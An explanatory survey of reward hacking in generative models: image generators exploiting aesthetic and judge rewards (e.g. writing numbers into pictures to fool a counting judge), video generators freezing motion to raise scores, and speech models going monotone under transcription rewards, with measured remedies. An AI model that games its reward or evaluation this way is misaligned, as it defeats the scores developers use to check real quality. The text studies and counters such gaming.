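DRaFT raised one aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, but it needs a reward with a usable gradient. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement by training a second network to imitate the reward and using that network's gradient. The generator is then optimised for an approximation of the reward, which is itself a proxy for the intended goal.

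Some researchers suspect that gradient methods exploit rewards more easily than methods such as DDPO. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trace this suspicion to an earlier study, where the explanation given was the methods' direct access to the reward's gradient. Following the gradient can produce changes that raise the score but that no person would value. DDPO can reinforce a flaw only after the generator has produced a picture containing it. Clark and colleagues showed how effective the gradient can be by training a generator to make pictures of mice, dogs and bears that an image classifier labelled as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures.

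This is inconclusive, because models trained with DDPO also learn to exploit the reward. Gradient methods also raise the proxy score faster, so after the same amount of training they have usually optimised it further. A fair test would compare the two approaches at the same proxy score.

### Exploits in the first experiments

When Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for producing small JPEG files, it removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. When they rewarded large files instead, it added fine noise and sharp edges, which are hard to compress, and eventually produced only noise. Training on an aesthetic score fitted to 176,000 human ratings turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. The highest-rated pictures in the ratings data were mostly artworks, so the generator had learned the raters' taste in art along with any general sense of quality.

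Black and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A multimodal model called LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The pictures came to match their prompts much better, but nearly all became more cartoon-like. The researchers suggest that LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily, or that the generator had mostly seen such scenes as cartoons.

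The same judge, LLaVA, failed when prompts asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the requested number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing led LLaVA to reward such pictures as if the count were correct.

Black and colleagues had no automatic way to stop training before a model deteriorated, so they chose the last good version of each model by hand. In one test they trained on ImageReward, another preference model, and used the aesthetic score as a held-out measure. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations.

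With DRaFT, pictures of animals improved at first and then became nearly identical. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic scorer, but even switching off 95% of it didn't work. Rewarding differences between pictures restored some variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised. A model trained on several preference rewards drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

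The most effective remedy for reward over-optimisation that Clark and colleagues tested was to scale back the changes after training. DRaFT stores the changes from training as an addition to the original parameters, so users can multiply the addition by a number below 1 to get a model between the original and the trained one. When they trained on HPS and checked the results with PickScore, a separate preference model, scaling back preserved the PickScore better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

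### How well reward models judge ordinary pictures

A reward model may be unreliable before anyone optimises against it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, collected 27,500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had three people judge whether each one matched its prompt. They then measured how often a reward model scored a matching picture above a non-matching one for the same prompt, where guessing would give 50%. On varied prompts, the rate was 76% for ImageReward and 75% for PickScore. On prompts that specified a number of objects, it was 66% for ImageReward, 73% for PickScore and 60% for CLIP, which was not trained on preferences.

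Kim and colleagues found that over-optimisation was most noticeable with rewards that agreed poorly with people. Their remedy scores a picture against its own prompt and against similar but wrong prompts. A picture for "two dogs" gets a high reward only if it fits "two dogs" much better than "three dogs". Combining this with averaging or otherwise pooling two reward models raised accuracy on counting prompts to 81%. Across the whole benchmark, comparing prompts raised accuracy from 76% to 78% and pooling raised it to 82%, so pooling accounted for most of the improvement.

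### What each kind of reward favours

Hong and colleagues compared three kinds of reward on the same generator, Janus-Pro. This model builds a picture from tokens, much as a language model writes text, so their results aren't specific to diffusion models. They represented each kind with one reward:

- HPS, a preference model, gives high scores to pictures that people are likely to choose.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks whether the objects named in the prompt are present.
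- A fine-tuned multimodal judge called ORM assesses whether the picture matches the prompt.

They trained one model on each of the three rewards and a fourth on HPS and the detector together, for about 3,000 steps each. Throughout training, they tracked eight scores. Four measured appearance or human preference (HPS, the aesthetic score, PickScore and DeQA), three measured how well the picture matched the prompt (the detector, ORM and VQAScore), and UnifiedReward measured both.

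Each reward mainly improved measures similar to itself. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's and ORM's scores. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward's score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. With HPS alone, the measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate improvements.

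The pictures showed the same biases. Training on HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, which persisted when Hong and colleagues added the detector. Training on the detector's score led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, which makes sense because the score depends only on those objects. Training on ORM led to similar scenes, probably because it too rewards a match with the prompt.

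Under every reward, the trained models made physically impossible pictures, with warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head. A picture with these faults can still have attractive colours and contain every requested object.

### A test with clean and distorted pictures

To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but people had judged one free of distortions and the other distorted. A reward received one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

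| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, HPS can't be distinguished from guessing, while the aesthetic score was higher for the distorted picture more often than chance would explain. The detector gave different scores to the two pictures in only 59 pairs. In those, it scored the clean picture higher 46 times (78%), almost as often as the best reward in the table. The other 143 pairs were ties, which provide no training signal against distortions.

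One pair of images shows shoes with rubber soles and a wooden chair. HPS scored the clean image 0.329 and the distorted one 0.336. The detector scored both 0.4, and ORM scored both a perfect 1.0.

The last reward in the table, ArtifactReward, is the one Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. It asks an existing multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is

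p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) ),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. They left the model's parameters unchanged and improved the question instead. Starting from a one-line question, an automatic procedure tried it on about 200 labelled pictures, used the mistakes to write new versions, and kept the best ones. One resulting version tells the model to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. In the shoe example, ArtifactReward gave the clean picture 0.75 and the distorted one 0.27.

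Hong and colleagues don't report whether they kept the test pairs separate from the pictures used to improve the question, so its accuracy on new pictures may be below 0.80. A better test is whether the reward helps in training. They added it to each of the earlier rewards and had GPT-4o rate the realism of the resulting pictures on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge:

| Training reward | 1B model, alone | 1B model, with ArtifactReward | 7B model, alone | 7B model, with ArtifactReward |
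|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. For the model with 1 billion parameters (1B) trained on HPS, the realism rating rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55, partly because the colours were less intense. Realism also rose from 0.49 to 0.56 in a model already trained on four rewards, so ArtifactReward adds something that a larger mixture of existing scores did not provide.

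By these ratings, every original reward made the small model's pictures more realistic than before training, even though the pictures were distorted and other measures fell. The small model was therefore hacking its rewards but wasn't over-optimised by the realism measure. In the 7B model, HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, while the aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65.

The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* also reports scores on a separate benchmark of faithfulness to reality. HPS training lowered both models' scores slightly, while ArtifactReward raised them well above the original models' scores. All these ratings come from AI judges, which may miss the same faults as the model behind ArtifactReward. Human ratings of the trained models' pictures would be stronger evidence.

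### Rewards that lag behind stronger generators

A reward model that improves a weak image generator may make a strong one worse. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues reported that older reward models often give lower scores to richly detailed pictures. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from short prompts and from versions that a language model had expanded with more detail. The detailed pictures had a higher average aesthetic score (6.78 against 6.56) but lower scores on CLIP (0.326 against 0.340) and ImageReward (0.914 against 0.955).

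They explain this with a rough formula for CLIP's score:

score ≈ S / √(T × V),

where T is the information in the text, V is the information in the picture and S is the information they share. Suppose that T is 10 and a plain picture has S = 8 and V = 16, which gives a score of 0.63. A richer picture might express the prompt slightly better, with S = 9, but contain much more that the prompt doesn't mention, with V = 36. Its score is only 0.47. CLIP doesn't actually calculate these quantities, so the formula is more of an analogy than a derivation.

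The effect was much weaker for two other preference models, HPS and PickScore. The average HPS score fell only from 0.277 to 0.276, and PickScore fell by 0.1%. In pairs that matched a detailed picture with one people had preferred in an older dataset, HPS scored the detailed picture higher 72% of the time and PickScore 75%. Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed picture in each pair was better because they had generated it with a stronger model and a fuller prompt.

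The generator collapsed when trained with CLIP as the reward. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Training on PickScore lowered the GenEval score only to 0.66, but the generator's pictures had distorted styles and colours.

Ba and colleagues' solution is to score a picture's match with the prompt separately from its quality. The model that scores the match has a training target that stops rising once a picture expresses the whole prompt, so extra detail isn't penalised. A second model scores quality from the picture alone. Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts and preferred the generator trained on the quality model's scores to the original generator 71% of the time. They also preferred the generator trained on both models' scores to one trained on PickScore 71% of the time.

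### Preference mode collapse

All these rewards score one picture at a time, so none measures whether a generator keeps making the same picture. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to this scoring, and argues that with optimisation the generator eventually makes only the type of picture with the highest average reward.

Under the tilted distribution, this can happen even when the reward model reflects people's choices perfectly. Suppose that a generator produces two styles equally often and that 55% of people prefer the first. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the first style higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With a penalty strength of b = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the first style by exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55. The second style's share falls from 50% to 2%, although 45% of people prefer it.

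Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss, which they call preference mode collapse, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, artistic styles, object layouts or lighting and colour. A generator that ignores these requests is less controllable as well as less varied.

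Their face measure is the average similarity between generated faces, so lower is better. Style coverage estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated pictures resemble, compared with other real paintings. Layout variety measures how much objects move between pictures for the same prompt, and tonal variety adds up the spread in saturation, brightness and contrast. They used FLUX.1 Dev, an open image generator, and trained it on HPS with four methods:

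| Training method | HPS | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, reached the highest HPS score and lost the most variety. Its style coverage fell by three quarters and its tonal variety by more than half. It drew nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people, and it didn't follow prompts for dark or black-and-white pictures. Adding CLIP to the reward raised style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133 but didn't restore the original variety.

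People also noticed the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators chose the model that best reflected the variety requested in each set of prompts. For lighting and colour, they chose the original model 27% of the time, DanceGRPO 10% and Flow-GRPO 8%.

D²-Align is Chen and colleagues' own method, and it corrects the reward before training the generator. HPS measures the similarity between two lists of numbers, one for the picture and one for the prompt. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the scores of overly glossy pictures, which brought them closer to human judgement. Instead of choosing words by hand, they learned a vector v to adjust the prompt's list e. They rescaled e + v and e − v to length one, called the results e₊ and e₋, and replaced e with

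e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋).

This applies the extrapolation used in classifier-free guidance to the reward model instead of the generator. Before the generator was trained, v was chosen to raise the corrected scores of pictures from the original generator, and it stayed fixed during training. The method may preserve variety because v shifts the reward towards the kinds of pictures the original generator already makes.

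The evaluators judged D²-Align's pictures the most varied in faces, styles, layouts and tones. In a separate comparison on 100 ordinary prompts, people chose its picture as the best of five 48% of the time. But D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, against 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and reached a lower HPS score than either. Some of its advantage may therefore come from weaker optimisation. The correction probably helps too, since the method did worse without it on every measure Chen and colleagues compared.

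## Video models that raise their score by moving less

A video generator can get a high reward by producing videos that hardly move. Asked for a horse galloping along a beach, it may produce a sharp, attractive horse whose legs barely move. Researchers call this motion collapse. The reward is usually an image reward averaged over the frames, a measure of how similar neighbouring frames are, or the output of a model trained to judge whole videos. These scores measure natural movement poorly or not at all, even though it is part of the intended goal.

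### Why a still video scores well

An image reward scores one frame at a time, and developers often average these scores to rate a video. Suppose that five frames score 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The video scores 0.70, but a clip that repeats the third frame five times scores 0.90. Repeating the best frame always raises the average unless all frames already score the same. The average also rises if the subject still moves but stays longer in a high-scoring pose.

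Temporal-consistency rewards favour stillness more directly. Developers use them to penalise objects that flicker or change shape between frames. One version uses an image network such as DINO to extract features from each frame, then measures how similar those features are in neighbouring frames. Another estimates optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. It shifts a frame along this flow and measures how much the result differs from the real next frame. This difference is called the warping error.

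A frozen clip has perfect similarity between neighbouring frames and a warping error of almost zero. Smooth, realistic movement does worse on both measures because it makes neighbouring frames less alike and uncovers parts of the scene that shifting the previous frame cannot reproduce.

### Lost motion in text-to-video models

Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes the problem in a generator with 13.6 billion parameters. Training the model to score higher on HPSv3, a newer version of the Human Preference Score, pushed it towards static videos, as Meituan illustrates with example frames.

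Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Forcing*, used ImageReward to train a model that generates video in successive chunks. When they scored randomly chosen frames, measured motion fell by more than 10 percentage points. They attribute the drop to ImageReward's lack of information about how one frame follows another. Scoring only the last frame preserved motion better, perhaps because it puts less direct pressure on all the frames to look alike.

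*GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained Wan2.1-1.3B, an open text-to-video model, on HPSv3 with three reinforcement learning methods. It measured motion with Dynamic Degree, the percentage of test videos in which the optical-flow network RAFT detects more than a set amount of movement. It also recorded the motion-quality score from VideoReward (called VideoAlign in some papers), a model trained on people's judgements of generated videos.

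| Training method | HPSv3 | Motion-quality score | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.70 | −0.34 | 48.6 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | −0.43 | 28.7 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 0.21 | 14.2 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 0.47 | 4.9 |

The method that raised HPSv3 most also produced the fewest videos with motion. The motion-quality score did not reflect this loss, since it rose under the two methods that removed the most motion. Dynamic Degree, which measures motion, fell again when Fu and colleagues trained on the motion-quality score itself.

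An average over many measures can also hide a loss of motion. VBench, a standard benchmark for video generators, combines 16 measures, including Dynamic Degree. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained Wan2.1-1.3B in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*. When the reward consisted of VideoReward's scores for text match, motion quality and visual quality, Dynamic Degree fell from 54.2 to 2.8. When HPSv3 replaced the visual-quality score, Dynamic Degree fell to 5.6, but the overall VBench score rose from 76.0 to 80.4.

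*CoRe* (2026) reports a similar loss of motion with a learned reward model that scores a video's latents. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion, fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and image quality also declined. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones, 0.75 against 0.55, so its scores no longer reflected quality.

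### The motion ladder

Video editing allows a more controlled test, because the source video shows how much movement there should be. If a user asks to change a walking person's coat from blue to red, the person should keep walking. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) made three altered versions of each of 120 edits from eight editing models, all the same length as the original edit. "Hold-2" keeps every second frame and shows it twice, "hold-4" keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen clip repeats the first frame throughout. They call this set a motion ladder.

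They then recorded how often each reward gave its highest score to one of the three altered versions, which they call the capture rate. Their main test was of a composite reward that combines match with the instruction, resemblance to the source video and temporal consistency. The table shows average scores and capture rates:

| Score | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
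| Warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
| DINO similarity | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Composite | – | – | – | – | 97% |
| Composite without temporal consistency | – | – | – | – | 62% |
| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
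| VideoReward, text match | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

The DINO figures show why even mild alteration raises the score. In a hold-2 clip, about half of the neighbouring pairs are identical, with a similarity of 1. Since the overall average is 0.919, the remaining pairs must average about 0.84, which is only slightly below the original's 0.869. The duplicated frames therefore raise the average much more than the larger jumps between them lower it.

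Three of the four candidates are altered, so random selection would give a capture rate of 75%. VideoScore and VideoReward's overall score are close to this and seem largely insensitive to the alterations, whereas the composite and the motion-quality score clearly favour the altered candidates. Without its temporal term, the composite does somewhat better than chance.

Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose AI judge, marked down the frozen clips but not the milder versions. It rated edits from UniVideo, another editing model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The frozen clips averaged 3.71, while the originals and the hold-4 clips both averaged 5.29 and the hold-2 clips averaged 5.38.

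Li and colleagues collected 500 votes from 25 people, who chose the original over hold-2 in 96% of votes and over hold-4 in 98%. They also chose it every time over a fake that applied the movement from a different video. On these three kinds of pair, the composite matched the majority vote only 32% of the time, and the motion-quality score matched it 23% of the time.

However, hold-2 and hold-4 clips show nearly the same movement in the same time, but in jumps. The votes may therefore reflect a dislike of stuttering more than a wish for more movement. The scored comparisons didn't include frozen or smoothly slowed clips, which look more like motion collapse.

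### What optimisation did to edited videos

A reward that favours stillness does harm only if optimisation can find still videos. Li and colleagues tested this on UniVideo in two ways. One was latent optimisation, in which they left the model unchanged and adjusted the starting noise of a single edit. They spent 40 steps matching the appearance of a reference edit, then 80 steps raising the composite reward, with the appearance terms capped so that only the temporal term could raise it further. In the second phase, motion fell by 55%, while the CLIP score for how well the video matched the prompt rose from 0.61 to 0.72. Optimising the temporal term can therefore remove motion, but this test does not show how much motion would disappear if all the terms could change freely.

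They also fine-tuned UniVideo by passing the reward's gradient back through the last denoising step, as in DRaFT. Motion fell by 28% across all edits and by 61% on those that had genuine movement to begin with. The 61% figure probably comes from only six videos. Li and colleagues report that their new reward preserved motion better than the composite on every video in this group, with a p-value of 0.016, which is what a sign test gives for six out of six.

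CLIP's measure of prompt match rose by 0.05 on the same videos. This increase offers little reassurance, because CLIP compares individual frames with the text, and its score hardly changed across the motion ladder.

The same composite had the opposite effect on CogVideoX-2b, another video model, raising motion by 19% on average over eight videos. Two other rewards reduced this model's motion, one based on VideoScore by 42% and one based on optical flow by 88%. A reward's capture rate on the ladder therefore isn't enough to predict what training on it will do to a particular model.

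Best-of-n, which can only choose among a model's own outputs, caused no comparable loss of motion on UniVideo. Its candidates differed from the deliberately altered clips. In *NoisEasier*, Pu and Kong (2026) found that best-of-n raised a text-to-video model's Dynamic Degree from 70.8 to 79.4, although their reward included a term for motion.

### A reward model that receives frame differences

Li and colleagues then built a reward model that is sensitive to motion. They started with a reward model they had trained on people's ratings of about 7,700 edits, based on Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads text and images. To find out what information it captured, they trained simple classifiers on its internal activations. These classifiers distinguished originals from frozen clips 96% of the time, but originals from hold-2 or hold-4 clips only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. Further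 training on pairs from the ladder didn't help with hold-2, and the model still scored the original higher in only 47% of pairs.

The repair therefore begins with a new input. For each pair of neighbouring frames, the program subtracts one from the other, pixel by pixel, and squashes the result to between −1 and 1:

Δ_t = tanh(x_(t+1) − x_t).

If nothing moves, every value is zero. The reward model receives these differences alongside the ordinary frames, so it doesn't have to recover small changes from features that barely reflect them.

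Next, Li and colleagues trained the model to score the original edit above the three altered versions. This alone could teach the model that more movement is always better, so they added clips with fake motion, in which each frame was randomly shifted by up to 6 pixels and rotated by up to 2 degrees. These clips contain plenty of change, but only from jitter, and they again trained the model to score the original higher.

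Training only on these comparisons made the model forget much of what it had learned about other aspects of quality. An additional training term keeps its scores correlated with those of the old reward model on ordinary edits. Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | Original scored above hold-2 | Original scored above fabricated motion | Correlation with human ratings |
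|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reward model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fabricated-motion clips | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the link to old scores | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

On the VE-Bench ladder, the complete model's capture rate was 0%. It might have done this by learning to spot duplicated frames, which leave differences of exactly zero, so Li and colleagues tested it on alterations it hadn't seen in training. When clips were slowed down fivefold by blending neighbouring frames, which avoids simple duplication, it scored the original higher in 95% of comparisons. The figure was 91% for clips with one long freeze and 100% for clips with several short ones. The model was less reliable on movement taken from another video, where it agreed with the majority of voters 77% of the time.

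When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the video models on this reward, motion rose by 1% in UniVideo's genuine-motion group and by 9% in CogVideoX-2b. Prompt match, as measured by CLIP, didn't change in UniVideo and rose by only 0.02 in CogVideoX-2b. Training on the new reward can therefore leave motion intact, but these results are little evidence that it also improves the edits. Longer training, with people judging the results, would be a harder test of the reward.

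### Adding a motion reward

A simpler remedy is to keep the existing reward and add a separate one for motion. Meituan trained LongCat-Video on scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. It computed a GRPO advantage for each score and added the advantages with fixed weights, so a still video that gained on visual quality could lose on motion. To compute each advantage, it divided by the largest standard deviation among the prompts rather than each prompt's own, so that tiny differences in score had less influence. In Meituan's examples, the motion reward counteracted the tendency towards static video while HPSv3 still improved the picture.

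Meituan's motion scorer is based on VideoReward, whose original motion-quality score was higher for the altered clips in 98% of Li and colleagues' cases. Meituan had trained its version further on its own labelled videos, which may explain why it worked better. Meituan also found that its scorer gave higher scores to videos with certain colours. A generator could have raised its score by changing colours instead of movement, so Meituan converted the videos to greyscale before scoring them.

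Other developers measure movement directly. Choi and colleagues use RAFT to estimate the flow between eight pairs of neighbouring frames in each video. Their reward is

average over the eight pairs of min(m/τ, 1),

where m is the average speed of the fastest 5% of pixels and τ is a threshold, about 11 pixels per frame for the videos from Wan2.1. When they added this to VideoReward's text-match and motion-quality scores and HPSv3, Dynamic Degree rose to 75.0, compared with 5.6 without it, and the overall VBench score rose from 80.4 to 84.1.

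This large rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dynamic Degree is almost the same calculation as the reward. Both use RAFT to compare the fastest 5% of pixels with a threshold, so Dynamic Degree can't serve as a held-out measure. The cap stops the reward from rising indefinitely with speed, but a video whose camera shook by 12 pixels per frame would still earn the maximum. VBench's separate score for smooth motion fell only from 98.5 before training to 98.4 after, so the videos don't seem to have become shakier.

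For SkyReels, a model that animates a starting image, Choi and colleagues changed the reward to discount movement shared by most of the picture. The reward also falls once movement exceeds 5 pixels per frame, and reaches zero at 8. Dynamic Degree rose from 64.6 to 72.4 with their training method, but fell to 47.6 and 51.2 with two other methods that used the same mixture of rewards. Fu and colleagues also found that adding a RAFT-based reward to HPSv3 reduced the loss of motion but did not prevent it.

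Pu and Kong tested each reward separately by optimising the random noise from which a fixed model generates a video. Optimising for HPSv2 alone lowered Dynamic Degree from 70.8 to 54.7. Optimising for their motion reward alone raised it to 85.6 but lowered the score for showing several requested objects from 54.5 to 47.7. With all the rewards together, Dynamic Degree was 71.4 and the score for showing several objects was 76.6.

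Their motion reward penalises abrupt changes in flow. It also subtracts the average flow of the whole picture, so panning the camera adds little to the reward. Zooming could still increase it, because zooming moves different parts of the picture in different directions. *Stream4D* (2026) reconstructs the moving scene in three dimensions. Its motion reward gives less credit when motion is jittery or when neighbouring points move at sharply different speeds, which often happens when objects tear or melt.

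People often don't want more movement. In Li and colleagues' data, the amount of motion in an edit barely correlated with human ratings (−0.09), while similarity to the source video's motion correlated at 0.40. When they added a reward for this similarity to their original reward model, the capture rate fell only from 51% to 31%, and optimising the combined reward increased motion by 52% in latent optimisation and 12% in fine-tuning.

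Text-to-video models have no source video to match, so the right amount of movement depends on the prompt. Choi and colleagues' motion reward doesn't use the prompt, so a video of a sleeping cat scores higher if the cat moves.

Fu and colleagues instead add example videos to the training, many of them from stronger generators such as Seedance and Kling. For about one prompt in six, four examples replace some of the model's own videos, and the model learns to imitate them while it continues to train on HPSv3. With the examples, Dynamic Degree ended at 44.4 rather than 4.9, and the HPSv3 score at 7.3 rather than 8.1. The model can learn from the examples how much movement suits a particular prompt, but Fu and colleagues selected many of them by their HPSv3 scores, which are largely insensitive to motion.

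## Speech generators scored by transcription and voice similarity

Text-to-speech models read a text aloud, often in the voice of a short reference recording. Developers can check the words automatically by transcribing the audio with a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the text. Most requests to chatbots and image generators can't be checked so simply. But people also want speech to sound natural, which a transcript doesn't measure. Some models trained to score well on this check have started to speak in a monotone, stretched their sentences to more than twice the length or failed to stop.

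### From a transcript to a reward

The usual measure is the word error rate. The program counts the words that the transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divides by the number of words in the text. For languages such as Chinese and Japanese, developers count characters instead. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a typical formula for turning this rate into a reward:

word reward = exp(−2.5 × word error rate).

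If the recogniser gets one word wrong in a 20-word sentence, the error rate is 0.05 and the reward is exp(−0.125), or 0.88. With four wrong words, the reward is 0.61.

Inworld adds two other scores. For voice similarity, a speaker-recognition network turns the generated speech and the reference recording each into a list of numbers. The similarity c of the two lists, between −1 and 1, gives a reward of (c + 1)/2. For sound quality, the DNSMOS network predicts how people would rate the audio from 1 to 5, and a rating of q gives a reward of (q − 1)/4.

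Suppose a model produces a lively reading and a flat reading of the sentence, both with c = 0.70 and q = 4.0. The recogniser gets one word wrong in the lively reading and none in the flat one. The lively reading scores 0.88 + 0.85 + 0.75 = 2.48 and the flat one 1.00 + 0.85 + 0.75 = 2.60, so GRPO makes the flat reading more probable. None of the three scores directly measures prosody, which includes intonation, pace and emphasis.

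Training on any one of these scores raised that score, and training on all three together raised all three. Listeners compared Inworld's finished models with other systems but not with the same models before reinforcement learning, so their votes don't show whether this training made the speech more natural.

### Does training on transcripts flatten speech?

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, tested this with a model that reads lines from Korean call-centre conversations. They trained it with GRPO on the character error rate and a related likelihood score. Then 27 listeners cast 596 votes on pairs of anonymous recordings, choosing the one with more natural pitch and flow:

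| Version | Character error rate | Listeners' Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.9% | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.2% | 754 |
| GRPO on transcription and voice similarity | 42.6% | 879 |
| DPO on people's choices, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| DPO on people's choices, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| DPO on people's choices, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

Training on transcription gave the lowest error rate but also the lowest listener rating. The original model was rated 396 Elo points higher, so listeners should prefer it about nine times in ten. The trained model's pitch also varied less, which supports the explanation that its speech had become monotonous. Careful, even speech may be easier to transcribe, although Shin and colleagues didn't test this.

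Adding voice similarity to the reward didn't solve the problem. The model often spoke the text but then failed to end the recording, and the error rate rose to 43%.

Shin and colleagues had more success with DPO, using 200 new human choices in each round. The model from the second round received the highest rating, but its 40-point lead over the original model means it would win only about 56% of comparisons between them. That lead could be due to chance, since nine systems shared 596 votes, and the models from the first and third rounds were rated below the original. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that training on preferences improved the model, although it is strong evidence that training on transcription harmed it.

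Other models haven't flattened in the same way. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, trained two speech models on word errors, voice similarity and DNSMOS together, because training on one score often improved it but worsened the others. Ten native speakers per language compared 30 samples and preferred the trained versions in both English and Chinese. Voice similarity also rose when measured with a network that wasn't used in training.

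CosyVoice 3 and F5-TTS had less freedom to change their delivery than the Korean model. Training changed only the part of CosyVoice 3 that fills in acoustic detail, not the language model that plans the speech. F5-TTS sets the length of its speech by a fixed rule.

*Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that listeners rated its model similarly before and after training on word errors and voice similarity. *SwanVoice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more expressive speech after training on pronunciation and voice similarity, but only from informal inspection. Training on these rewards therefore risks flattening speech, but doesn't necessarily do so. None of these studies had listeners rate one model at several strengths of optimisation, so they don't show when the harm begins.

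### Stretched, shortened and silent speech

A transcript can hide mispronunciations as well as flat delivery. Japanese kanji, characters that stand for words or parts of words, often have several readings. For example, the character for "person" is read *hito* on its own but *jin* or *nin* in many compounds. If a model uses the wrong reading, a recogniser may still infer the intended word from context and write the correct character.

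In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a recogniser that transcribes speech into kana, characters that spell out sounds. They compared its transcript with the correct reading and turned the error rate e into a reward of 1 − tanh(3e), so one wrong character in 20 gives a reward of 0.85.

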